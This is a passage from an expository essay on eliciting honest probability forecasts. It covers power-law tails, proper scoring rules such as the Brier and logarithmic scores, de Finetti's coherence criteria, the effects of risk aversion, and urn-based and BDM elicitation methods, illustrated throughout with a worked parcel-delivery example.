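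To measure the gap, Taleb divides the average outcome beyond a distant threshold by the threshold. For a bell curve, this ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises, and it is 1.14 at the level that the outcome exceeds one time in a hundred. Some quantities have **power-law tails**, where the chance of exceeding a high threshold *K* shrinks in proportion to *K* raised to the power −*α*. For these, the ratio approaches *α*/(*α* − 1). When a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, *α* is about 1.16 and the ratio is more than 7.

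Real markets are milder than that. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, estimated *α* for weekly returns on the FTSE 100, an index of large British shares, at 2.35 for falls and 3.25 for rises, which gives ratios of 1.74 and 1.44. The index fell by more than about 6% in one week out of a hundred. If Davis's estimate holds beyond that point, the average fall in those weeks was a little over 10%, compared with about 7% under a bell curve. Somebody who knew only how often such weeks occur would have underestimated the damage, but by much less than a factor of seven.

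A heavier tail makes the test harder. Suppose no parcel takes less than 2 days, and the chance of waiting more than *t* days is (2/*t*) to the power *α*. One forecaster correctly believes that *α* is 1.16, and another thinks it is 1.3.

| | *α* = 1.16 | *α* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.6 days | 3.4 days |
| Chance of more than 10 days | 15.5% | 12.3% |
| Chance of more than 100 days | 1.1% | 0.6% |
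| Mean | 14.5 days | 8.7 days |

The two forecasters are almost indistinguishable on yes-no questions. It would take about 500 parcels to clearly separate their records on the 10-day question. But the second forecaster would happily sell a linear contract at 10 days, win 85% of the time and lose an average of $4.50 per parcel. This supports Taleb's point that a forecaster can win most bets and still lose money on average.

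A linear contract is a stack of yes-no tickets, so anyone whose probabilities were right at every threshold would also have the right mean. Yes-no questions fall short only when too few are asked. Taleb anticipates this reply in a footnote, saying that copying an open-ended payoff takes an infinite series of bets, which would turn a prediction market into a financial market. But for many payoffs the series is finite. Ten tickets cover every possible outcome for Ann's parcel, and a capped contract needs only the thresholds within its cap.

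The reply is weaker for the heavy-tailed parcel. Thresholds beyond 100 days contribute 6.7 days of its 14.5-day mean, and the parcel passes each of them about one time in a hundred or less. A forecaster who rounded all these chances down to zero would price the contract at 7.8 days. The rounding would add at most about 0.0001 to the average squared error on any one of the yes-no questions, where always answering 50% scores 0.25. A record of yes-no forecasts would have to be enormous to expose a mistake that small, but on the linear contract the forecaster would lose $6.70 a parcel.

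## A two-sided bet at a random price: how a bundle of bets becomes a scoring rule

Under the linear contract, as under de Finetti's original bet, Ann has an incentive to report honestly only if somebody picks the side that is worse for her. Picking the side at random, as in Tabarrok's plan, doesn't give her that incentive. Drawing the price at random and letting her report determine which side she takes works better.

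1. Ann reports a probability *r* for an event, here that her parcel takes 3 days or longer.
2. A computer draws a price *z* between $0 and $1, with every price equally likely.
3. If *z* is below *r*, she buys a ticket at that price, which pays $1 if the event happens. If *z* is above *r*, she sells one.

Suppose she reports 70%. If the computer draws $0.45, she buys and either gains $0.55 on a slow parcel or loses $0.45 on a fast one. If it draws $0.90, she sells and either loses $0.10 on a slow parcel or keeps $0.90 on a fast one.

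To find what a report earns on average, let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. We add up her gains over all the prices at which she buys, then over all those at which she sells:

∫₀ʳ (*x* − *z*) d*z* + ∫ᵣ¹ (*z* − *x*) d*z* = (*xr* − *r*²/2) + (1/2 − *r*²/2 − *x* + *xr*) = 1/2 − *x* + 2*xr* − *r*².

Since *x* is either 0 or 1, *x*² = *x*, and the total is 1/2 − (*x* − *r*)². The experimenter could skip the computer and pay Ann 50 cents minus the squared distance between her report and the outcome. That squared distance is the **Brier score**, a penalty Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

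| Ann reports | Paid if 3 days or longer | Paid if 2 days | She expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 60% | $0.34 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| 70% | $0.41 | $0.01 | $0.29 |
| 80% | $0.46 | −$0.14 | $0.28 |
| 100% | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.20 |

Honest reporting is now strictly best. Ann would rather buy at any price below $0.70 and sell at any price above it. If she reports 60%, she ends up on the wrong side only when the price lands between $0.60 and $0.70, which happens one time in ten. She then sells a ticket worth $0.70 to her for about $0.65, so she expects to lose 5 cents instead of gaining 5 by buying. That 10-cent difference, one time in ten, accounts for the missing cent in the table. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *r* gives up (*p* − *r*)² on average.

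Her neighbor's opinion no longer matters to Ann, because nobody chooses anything after hearing her report. She doesn't have to worry about a man from the depot either, since a random price tells her nothing about the parcel. She always gets the side she prefers, so she expects a profit of at least $0.25 at the experimenter's expense, whatever her belief. An experimenter who agreed with her 70% would expect to lose $0.29. A $0.25 fee to take part wouldn't change her best answer, but the bet would still favor her unless she believed exactly 50%.

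The same method works for a quantity. The computer draws a random price between 0 and 12 days for a linear contract, which Ann buys if the price is below her report and sells if it is above. Averaged over the random price, her payoff is an amount that doesn't depend on her report, minus (*x* − *r*)²/12, where *x* is now the delivery time in days. Her best report is her mean of 4.3 days, and reporting her median of 3 would cost her 1.3²/12, or about $0.14, on average.

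Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first looking for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". De Finetti later reported having invented the same rule himself. In 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy became the first to state clearly what makes such a rule work. A scoring rule is **proper** if no other report can beat the true belief, and strictly proper if no other report can tie with it either.

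### Lines, a V and a curve

In 1971 the American statistician Leonard Savage published a graph that shows which payments are proper. Healy builds it up in his lecture, one bet at a time. The forecaster's belief runs along the bottom, from 0 to 100%, and expected money runs up the side. Every bet on the event is a straight line. Its height at the left end is what the bet pays if the event doesn't happen, and its height at the right end is what the bet pays if it does. In between, the height is the bet's expected value to someone with that belief.

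As a person's probability for the event goes from 0% to 100%, their expected gain from buying a ticket at $0.40 rises in a straight line from −$0.40 to +$0.60, and their expected gain from selling it falls from +$0.40 to −$0.60. The two lines cross at 40%. A person free to choose a side gets whichever line is higher, so their expected gain forms a V with its point at 40%. From the choice, the experimenter learns only whether the person's probability is above or below 40%.

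Adding bets to the menu separates beliefs more finely. Suppose Healy offers a subject $100 if an event happens, $100 if it doesn't, or a sure $75. People who think the event's probability is below 25% bet against it, people who think it is above 75% bet on it, and everyone else takes the $75. With more and more bets, the V becomes a chain of short segments and finally a smooth curve.

For the random-price bet, the curve is the average of the V's for all the prices. Its height at belief *p* is 1/2 − *p*(1 − *p*), so it is U-shaped, falling from $0.50 at the ends to $0.25 in the middle. Each report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at one point. Reporting 70% gives the line from $0.01 to $0.41, which touches the curve at a belief of 70%, where the height is $0.29. Reporting 50% gives a flat line at $0.25, which lies below the curve everywhere except at 50%. Ann does best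 by choosing the line that touches the curve at her own belief.

Savage showed that this holds in general. A payment rule is proper exactly when its lines all touch the same convex curve from below, and it is strictly proper when that curve has no straight stretches.

The picture also shows why a natural-looking rule fails. Suppose the experimenter pays *r* dollars if the event happens and 1 − *r* dollars if it doesn't. All the lines for this rule pass through the same point, at a belief of 50% and a height of $0.50. To the right of that point, the line for a report of 100% is the highest, and to the left, the line for a report of 0 is. The curve is again a V, so a forecaster who wants the highest expected payoff has no reason to report anything but 0 or 100%.

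The heights on this graph are expected values, so the argument assumes a risk-neutral forecaster. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) extends Savage's picture to forecasters whose risk aversion is known. It draws the lines using the utility of each payment instead of its dollar amount.

### Weighted mixtures of bets

The computer can weight some prices more heavily than others, and ordinary decisions give a reason to do so. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. She should take it when the chance of rain is above 40%. Compared with leaving it at home, taking it leaves her 3 better off if it rains and 2 worse off if it stays dry, the same as buying five $1 tickets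 on rain at $0.40 each.

Every yes-or-no decision that depends on one event is a bet at some price in this sense. Someone who forms a belief before knowing which decisions they will use it for is in the same position as Ann waiting for the computer's draw. Some prices may be more likely than others or come with larger stakes. Multiplying how likely each price *z* is by the size of its stake gives a weight *w*(*z*).

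A forecast of *r* then leads to two kinds of mistake. If the event happens, the forecaster regrets passing up the ticket at every price above *r*, each of which would have earned 1 − *z*. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster regrets buying at every price below *r*, each of which lost *z*. The total penalties are

- if the event happens: ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − *z*) *w*(*z*) d*z*
- if it doesn't: ∫₀ʳ *z* *w*(*z*) d*z*.

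Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that essentially every proper scoring rule has this form. Such a rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every price. If the weight is zero between, say, 20% and 30%, no bet depends on where in that range the belief lies, so every report in that range gets the same score.

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − *r*)² and *r*², the two halves of the Brier score. The weight is 2 for Ann's random-price bet because being on the wrong side costs her twice, once for selling a ticket she shouldn't have sold and once for not buying the one she should have bought. On Savage's graph, the weight at a price is how sharply the curve bends there (its second derivative). The graph of a single bet is a V, which bends only at its point.

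With the weight 1/(*z*(1 − *z*)), which grows without limit toward both ends, the same formulas become

- if the event happens: ∫ᵣ¹ (1/*z*) d*z* = −ln *r*
- if it doesn't: ∫₀ʳ 1/(1 − *z*) d*z* = −ln(1 − *r*).

This is the **logarithmic score**, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. The forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Ann reported 70%, so her penalty is 0.36 if the parcel is slow and 1.20 if it comes in 2 days.

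A computer can't draw prices in proportion to this weight, because the weights add up to infinity. But it can draw every price with equal chance and change the number of tickets instead. To match the logarithmic score, Ann would trade 2 tickets at a price of $0.50, about 50 at $0.01 and about 500 at $0.001. Someone who reports 0% must sell at all these prices, and there is no limit on what they could lose.

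Paying a bet at one random price is noisier than paying the average over all prices. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) calculated the added noise in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, which scores language models whose makers hide their probabilities. For each question, they find out only whether the hidden probability is above one random threshold, and they weight any resulting mistake as Schervish's formula requires. Averaged over many questions, this gives the right score for any strictly proper rule. The randomness adds at most 1/3 to the variance of each Brier score. For the logarithmic score, the extra variance can be very large if the model is often confidently wrong, because most of the penalty then comes from a few thresholds near 0 or 1.

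Schervish's formula needs a small patch for rules whose payments jump. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, found a form that needs no such patch and uses only one of the two payments. Take any payment *T*(*r*) for the case where the event happens, as long as it never falls when the report rises. Then the payment for the other case has to be

*F*(*r*) = *C* − *rT*(*r*)/(1 − *r*) + ∫ from 1/2 to *r* of *T*(*u*)/(1 − *u*)² d*u*,

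where *C* is any constant. (The only other freedom is to make *F* lower still for a report of exactly 100%.) If *T* is −(1 − *r*)², the second term is *r*(1 − *r*) and the third is 1/2 − *r*, so *F* is a constant minus *r*², and we have the Brier score again.

Pruss's formula can also repair the rule that paid *r* dollars or 1 − *r* dollars. The payment of *r* dollars if the event happens can stay, but the payment if it doesn't should be *r* + ln(1 − *r*) dollars plus a constant. With the constant at zero, Ann's report of 70% earns her $0.70 if the parcel is slow and costs her about $0.50 if it is fast. Given her beliefs, every other report has a lower expected payoff.

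### De Finetti's second criterion

De Finetti adopted the squared penalty because he was worried about opponents, and he used it to give a second definition of coherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe both definitions in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. Under the first, forecasts are incoherent if bets based on them can guarantee the forecaster a loss. Under the second, they are incoherent if some other set of forecasts would have a smaller total penalty whatever happened.

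Scored as forecasts, Ann's incoherent prices of $0.60 for rain and $0.50 for no rain lose to 0.55 and 0.45:

| Forecasts for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

De Finetti proved geometrically that the two criteria always agree. On a graph with the forecast for rain along the bottom and the forecast for no rain up the side, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between them. The total penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The point (0.60, 0.50) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line, (0.55, 0.45), is closer to both outcomes, so its penalty is smaller whether or not it rains. With more events,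 the line becomes a flat-sided solid with the possible outcomes at its corners.

If an opponent has stakes that make Ann lose for certain, she can reduce her penalty in every case by subtracting a small multiple *ε* of each stake from the matching forecast. This lowers the price of whatever she was made to buy. Her total penalty changes by 2*ε* times her gain from the bets, which is negative, plus *ε*² times the sum of the squared stakes. When *ε* is small enough, the first term outweighs the second, so the penalty falls. In the rain example her gain is −$0.10 and both stakes are 1, so the change is −0.2*ε* + 2*ε*². This is lowest at *ε* = 0.05, which moves her forecasts from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.45.

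No rival, however, can beat coherent forecasts in every case. Such a rival would have a smaller expected penalty under the probabilities the forecasts express, but coherent forecasts already have the smallest expected penalty under those probabilities.

The last argument uses only the fact that the rule is strictly proper. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that the whole equivalence holds for every continuous strictly proper rule, and that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast does better whatever happens. Under the logarithmic score, for instance, 0.55 and 0.45 again beat 0.60 and 0.50 in both cases. Schervish and his coauthors covered conditional forecasts, which are penalized only if the condition is met. They also allowed discontinuous rules, for which the better rival may have to be a forecast drawn at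 random. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, removed the requirement that the total penalty be a sum over events.

This gives defenders of coherence an answer to the Thought Police objection. A forecaster who breaks the second criterion is further from the truth than necessary, whatever happens, while a sure loss of money may show only that a belief is expensive to hold. The philosopher James Joyce has argued for the rules of probability from accuracy alone.

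Levinstein points out that the argument depends on how one measures distance from the truth. Suppose somebody will draw one ball from an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball. Forecasts of 1/3 for each color are off by 2/3 for the color drawn and by 1/3 for each of the other two, a total of 4/3. Forecasts of 0 for each color are off by 1 for the color drawn and by 0 for the others, a total of 1. If distance is the sum of these errors, the absurd forecasts are closer to the truth than the sensible ones whichever ball is drawn. Joyce needs a reason to exclude this measure that doesn't already assume that honest probabilities should score best. Levinstein's practical reason is that a person who wants beliefs to act on, and doesn't know which bets they will face, will arrive at a proper scoring rule by Schervish's route. This seems convincing to me, but it makes the argument depend on bets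 again.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The Brier score handles one event, but Ann's beliefs about the parcel give a forecast for every event of the form "*t* days or less". Her cumulative distribution lists these forecasts. The **continuous ranked probability score**, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, is the total of her Brier scores over all thresholds *t*. For example, her forecast is 30% at every threshold between 2 and 3 days. If the parcel takes 3 days, it has not arrived by any of those thresholds, so her penalty at each is 0.3², and this 1-day stretch adds 0.09 to her total.

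| Thresholds | Her forecast | Length | Penalty if it takes 3 days | Penalty if it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 days | 30% | 1 day | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| 3 to 4 days | 60% | 1 day | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| 4 to 10 days | 80% | 6 days | 6 × 0.2² = 0.24 | 6 × 0.8² = 3.84 |
| Total | | | 0.49 | 4.29 |

Ann's penalty is 0.89 days for a 2-day parcel and 0.69 days for a 4-day one, and she expects an average of 1.41 days. The penalty is also a bundle of two-sided bets, since the experimenter could have the computer draw a random threshold *t* between 0 and 10 days and a random price, then have Ann buy or sell a ticket on "*t* days or less" according to the distribution she stated. Given her beliefs, stating any other distribution would raise her expected penalty, so a single payment gets her to reveal everything she revealed one quantile at a time in the over-under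 bets.

If she had to state a single delivery time as though she were sure of it, her penalty would be the distance between that time and the outcome. Her best choice would therefore be her median of 3 days, with an expected penalty of 1.9 days. Stating her mean of 4.3 days would raise it to 2.28. Reporting her uncertainty gives an expected penalty about half a day lower than the best single time does.

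Meteorologists use this score more than any other for quantities such as temperature, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. One attraction is that it takes into account how close a forecast was to the outcome. Suppose Ann's neighbor shares her beliefs except that he puts the customs case at 9 days, and the parcel takes 10. His penalty is 4.65, a little more than hers. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Ann gave 10 days a 20% chance, so her logarithmic score is 1.61, but his is infinite, as it would be if he had ruled out any delay.

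### Which errors cost most

Honest reporting is best under every strictly proper rule, but the expected penalty for a dishonest report varies because the rules use different weights. The table shows this penalty for three dishonest reports.

| Believes | Reports | Cost by the Brier score | Cost by the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.037 |
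| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

The Brier score penalizes the last error a hundredth as much as either of the other two, but the logarithmic score penalizes it nearly twice as much as the first.

The economist Reinhard Selten objected that this feature of the logarithmic score makes giving zero probability to something extremely improbable "an unforgivable sin". *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes him and compares daily solar flare probabilities that four institutions issued in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean agency's average logarithmic score was infinite, because a single forecast of 0 or 100% that turns out wrong makes the whole average infinite.

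Levinstein suggests choosing the weights to fit the decisions that depend on the forecast. For the chance that your house burns down this year, the difference between 1% and 0.01% determines how much insurance to buy, so the weights should be heavy near zero. They should eventually fade out at even smaller chances, since nobody acts differently on one in a million and one in ten million. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the chance is above or below about a half. The spherical score, another strictly proper rule, gives a probability of 50% nearly three times the weight of one near 0 or 100%, and Levinstein thinks it is a fair approximation for rain.

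Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, take the same approach to thunderstorm forecasts at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. In one example, a city cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a storm is above 60%. Forecast errors that don't cross 60% do not affect the city, though they may matter a great deal to somebody else.

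An evaluator who doesn't know who will use the forecasts can put off choosing weights by drawing a **Murphy diagram**, which plots a forecaster's average penalty at each price before any weighting. The area under the plot is the average Brier score. If one forecaster's plot is lower than another's at every price, that forecaster scores better under every proper scoring rule and is more useful to every decision maker. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's flare forecasts had a lower plot than the Korean ones at every price.

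The plots often cross, and then the ranking depends on the weights. This can happen even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025) construct two such forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by the spherical score. Neither score is wrong, because every decision problem under uncertainty produces its own proper scoring rule, as Foster and Hart also show.

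### Paying for effort

So far Ann's beliefs have been fixed. A real forecaster can do research, and the weights also determine how much research is worthwhile.

If Ann could learn the delivery time for certain, her expected payment in the random-price bet would rise from $0.29 to $0.50, so she would pay up to $0.21 for a call to the depot. A tracking page that would move her belief to either 65% or 75%, with equal chances, would raise her expected payment by only a quarter of a cent. If the computer always drew a price of $0.50, the page would be worth nothing, because she would buy in either case. If it always drew $0.70, the page would be worth 5 cents, because she would buy at 75% and sell at 65%. Evidence is valuable where the curve on Savage's graph bends sharply, and the weights measure how sharply it bends.

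Healy's lecture includes an argument for the Brier score on these grounds. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, as they do when a forecaster earns chances of winning a prize, the slope of the curve can increase by at most 2 from one end to the other. The Brier score spreads that increase evenly, which makes the curve's smallest bend as large as possible. An experimenter who has no idea what a subject believes can therefore do no better than the Brier score in the worst case.

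*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies how much evidence a forecaster will gather. An expert must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and at first thinks every bias equally likely. Today, the expert can flip the coin as many times as they like, at a fixed cost per flip. Each flip moves the expert's estimate less than the one before, so the gain from flipping shrinks, and the expert stops when the gain no longer covers the cost.

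The stopping point is roughly where the expected gain from one more flip equals its cost *c*. After *n* flips of a coin with bias *p*, one more flip moves the estimate by about √(*p*(1 − *p*))/*n*. The expected gain is half the bend of the curve, *w*(*p*), times the square of that movement, so the stopping point is *n* ≈ √(*w*(*p*) *p*(1 − *p*)/(2*c*)).

To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that an expert who never flips expects nothing and all rules pay a perfectly informed expert the same on average. If that average is $100 and a flip costs 1 cent, the formula gives these numbers of flips:

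| Coin's chance of heads | Flips under the Brier score | Flips under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 173 | 161 |
| 20% | 139 | 161 |
| 5% | 75 | 161 |

Under the logarithmic score, the weight exactly offsets the smaller movements near 0 and 1, so the expert works equally hard on every coin. The Brier score gives the expert less reason to work on a coin the more lopsided it is.

Neyman and colleagues proved that, as flips become cheap, the expert's average error is proportional to the fourth root of the cost per flip, multiplied by an index. The index is the integral from 0 to 1 of (*x*(1 − *x*)/*w*(*x*))^(1/4), which is about 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.260 for the logarithmic score. With flips at 1 cent, the estimates are off by about 2.6 percentage points on average under the Brier score and 2.5 under the logarithmic score. They also found the unique rule with the lowest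 index.

Even with the best scoring rule, the expert's average error falls only with the fourth root of the payment, so halving the error means paying sixteen times as much. An experimenter on a budget will therefore often gain more by making evidence easier to gather than by improving the scoring rule.

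## Comparing a bet with an urn: removing the effect of attitudes to risk

So far Ann has judged every bet by its expected value alone. Many people also care how low a payment could be. This is enough to change what they report under the Brier score, even though a risk-neutral forecaster does best under that score by reporting honestly.

### How a dislike of risk moves the answer

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a **utility** function, which gives the value a person places on each amount of money. Someone with square-root utility values $100 at 10 and $25 at 5, so an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 5 to them, the same as a sure $25. A person who would take a sure amount below a gamble's expected value instead of the gamble is **risk-averse**.

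Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that her parcel will take 4 days or less. Suppose she now has square-root utility, and an experimenter pays her $100 × (1 − the squared distance between her report and the outcome).

| Ann reports | Paid if 4 days or less | Paid if 10 days | Expected payment | Sure amount she likes equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| 70% | $91.00 | $51.00 | $83.00 | $82.08 |
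| 74% | $93.24 | $45.24 | $83.64 | $82.27 |
| 80% | $96.00 | $36.00 | $84.00 | $81.69 |
| 90% | $99.00 | $19.00 | $83.00 | $78.00 |

The honest report has the highest expected payment, but Ann prefers to say 74%. She gives up 36 cents on average and gets $9.24 more if customs stops the parcel. Her exact answer maximizes 0.8√(1 − (1 − *r*)²) + 0.2√(1 − *r*²), so it satisfies 16(1 − *r*)³(1 + *r*) = *r*³(2 − *r*), which gives *r* ≈ 0.737. A more risk-averse Ann would report a probability closer to 50%, where the payment is certain.

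A dislike of risk can also shift the answer in the other direction. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2009) had people bet with nine imaginary bookmakers, whose odds implied chances of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Each person picked a side with every bookmaker, knowing that only one bet would count. The odds at which they changed sides indicated their belief.

A risk-neutral Ann would bet on a delivery within 4 days with the first seven bookmakers and against it with the ninth. At the ninth bookmaker's odds, a $1 stake returns $1.11 if the parcel is quick and $10 if it isn't. If Ann's utility is instead the square root of the payoff, she values the bet on a quick delivery at 0.8 × √1.11 = 0.84 and the bet against it at 0.2 × √10 = 0.63, so she bets on a quick delivery with all nine. The experimenter would conclude that she thinks a quick delivery is at least 90%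 likely. Betting on the favorite is the cautious choice here, whereas under the Brier score the cautious choice is to report 50%.

### Keeping the stakes small

De Finetti knew about this problem and addressed it with what he called the hypothesis of rigidity. He argued that if the payments are small, each extra unit of money is worth nearly the same to a person, so the experimenter can ignore the curvature of their utility.

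The numbers support him if Ann thinks of the payment as an addition to her savings. With no savings, she reports 73.7%. With $100 she would report 77.2%, with $1,000 about 79.6%, and with $10,000 about 79.95%. But people don't always think this way, and laboratory experiments have often found risk aversion over small sums.

Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found a deeper flaw. Small payments aren't enough if the rest of a person's fortune depends on the event. Suppose Ann's parcel contains stock for her business. She will have $10,000 if it arrives within 4 days and only $2,500 if customs stops it. With square-root utility, an extra dollar matters twice as much to her in the second case. A ticket that pays when customs stops the parcel works like insurance, and the most she would give for a small one is

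(0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1/3 of its payout.

She prices the opposite ticket at two thirds, though she believes 80%. Shrinking the ticket to one cent does not change her prices, and she would also report about 67% for a small Brier-score payment. Her two prices add up to 100%, so they are coherent, and the experimenter cannot tell from them that they differ from her beliefs.

Kadane and Winkler therefore add a condition to de Finetti's, which is that the person's fortune, apart from the payments for the forecast, must be independent of the event. Andersen and colleagues note that a risk-neutral person doesn't need this condition, since an extra dollar matters equally to them whether or not the event happens. The condition excludes many well-informed forecasters. The firm owners who forecast their own revenue, for example, don't meet it because their wealth depends on that revenue.

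### Why no fixed payment suits everyone

An experimenter who knew Ann's utility could adjust the payments to it. If her utility is the square root of the payment, the experimenter can square the score, so a report of 80% earns $100 × 0.96² = $92.16 if the event happens and $100 × 0.36² = $12.96 if it doesn't. Ann values these payments at 9.6 and 3.6, in proportion to the original scores, so reporting her true belief is again her best choice.

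Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, proved that no payment fixed by the report and the outcome can elicit a probability from everyone, whatever their attitude to risk. A slightly higher report pays a little more if the event happens and a little less if it doesn't. At the best report, these two effects balance, and the balance depends on how much an extra dollar matters to the forecaster at each payment. So two people who both believe the event is 80% likely but value money differently can't both do best by reporting 80%, unless the two payments for that report are equal.

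*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (November 2026) identifies every fixed-payment rule that keeps honesty a best choice at all degrees of risk aversion for people with exponential utility, whose choices never change when the same sum is added to every outcome. Under any such rule, reports strictly between 0 and 100% can lead to at most two different bets. Either every such report pays the same, or the rule pays more if the outcome reported as more likely happens and less if it doesn't. Only reports of exactly 0 or 100% can carry a larger penalty for being wrong.

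The proof starts with people who are extremely risk-averse. They judge a bet by its smaller payment, so the smaller payment has to be the same for every report in between. If two reports both pay that amount when the event happens, they can differ only in what they pay when it doesn't, and everybody would choose the one that pays more. This leaves two bets, one that makes the smaller payment if the event happens and one that makes it if the event doesn't. Extremely risk-averse people choose the bet that is less likely to make the smaller payment, so they must switch between the two at 50%. For the switch to stay at 50% for every degree of risk aversion, the two larger payments must be equal.

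Under such a rule, Ann would reveal only that she thinks a quick delivery is more likely than not. Naming a price of $1 to the man from the depot would reveal just as much.

Risk aversion also changes how much forecasters will pay for evidence. Suppose a rule of this kind pays $1 for a correct guess, and a forecaster whose probability is 50% can buy a clue that will move it to 25% or 75%. The clue is worth 25 cents to a risk-neutral forecaster, about 26 cents to a moderately risk-averse one and almost nothing to an extremely risk-averse one.

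### The urn comparison

Fixing the prizes and varying the chance of winning removes the effect of attitudes to risk. Scherbaum (2013), in *De Finetti's Game*, describes someone waiting for an exam result who can choose between two bets. In the first, they win €1,000 if they passed and pay €1,000 if they failed. In the second, they win €1,000 if they draw a red ball from an urn and pay €1,000 if they draw a black one. If they prefer the exam bet, red balls are added to the urn until they find the two bets equally good. The share of red balls is then the probability they assign to having passed. Borel's comparison of an event with a throw of dice works in the same way.

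Suppose Ann can choose between winning $20 if the parcel takes 4 days or less and winning $20 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She chooses the parcel when 60 of the balls are red and the urn when 90 are red. When 80 are red, she doesn't mind which bet she gets.

Her utility for money drops out of the comparison. If *u* stands for utility and *p* for the chance of winning, either bet is worth

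*p* × *u*($20) + (1 − *p*) × *u*($0) = *u*($0) + *p* × (*u*($20) − *u*($0)).

This rises with *p* for anyone who prefers $20 to nothing. With only two possible prizes, such a person always prefers the bet more likely to pay $20, so people with the same beliefs will stop at the same urn whatever their attitudes to risk.

The comparison even works for some people who don't maximize expected utility. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, describes Bob, who thinks a coin is fair and values every dollar equally, yet will pay only 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, Bob gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of only 10%. Anyone who read his price as his belief would think he gave heads a 10% chance. But Bob doesn't care whether the $1 prize is on heads or tails, which shows that he thinks them equally likely. Because he always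 gives more weight to likelier events, he would also match heads with an urn that is half red.

The urn doesn't solve the problem that Kadane and Winkler found. If Ann's fortune is $10,000 after a quick delivery and $2,500 after a slow one, she matches the quick delivery with about 67 red balls. The parcel bet pays her only when she is well off, while the urn sometimes pays her when she needs the money more. She again faces more than two possible results, since her total wealth depends on the parcel as well as on the prize. Ramsey avoids this difficulty by insisting on propositions that a person doesn't care about for their own sake.

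### Drawing the urn at random

Ann has no reason to be honest about her matching urn unless her answer affects what she wins. The best-known solution is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method (BDM), published in 1964 as a way to find out what a thing is worth to someone. In *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, Healy (2020) presents it as a long list of simple questions. To value a cheeseburger, Healy would ask whether a person prefers the burger or one cent, the burger or two cents, and so on up to $20. As with the list of choices that found Ann's median, the experimenter picks one question at random and gives the person what they chose.

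To measure beliefs, each row offers Ann a choice between $20 if the parcel takes 4 days or less and a stated chance of $20, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. She only has to name the row at which she would switch to the stated chance. Suppose she thinks the parcel has an 80% chance of arriving in that time. If she says 80, she gets the option she prefers on every row. If she says 60, then on rows 61 to 79 she gets a chance of between 61% and 79% when she could have had 80%, and her overall chance of winning falls from about 82% to 80%.

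This is the random-price bet with its payments changed. The computer draws an urn instead of a price, and Ann takes the parcel or the urn instead of buying or selling a ticket. There is still no opponent, and the experimenter still pays for everything. If Ann is honest, she expects to win about $16.40, so the comparison, like the Brier score, is not a fair bet.

Healy traces the idea to Savage's 1954 book, and the economist David Grether applied it to beliefs in 1981. It needs only a mild assumption: a person won't make one set of choices if another set is better on one row and no worse on the rest. This requires people to treat each row as a separate choice. In a 2018 experiment, Healy and the economist Alexander Brown found that subjects answered truthfully when each row appeared on its own screen in random order, but not when all the rows were on one screen. Healy still recommends the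 single list, because a hundred separate screens are rarely practical.

### Paying in chances of a prize

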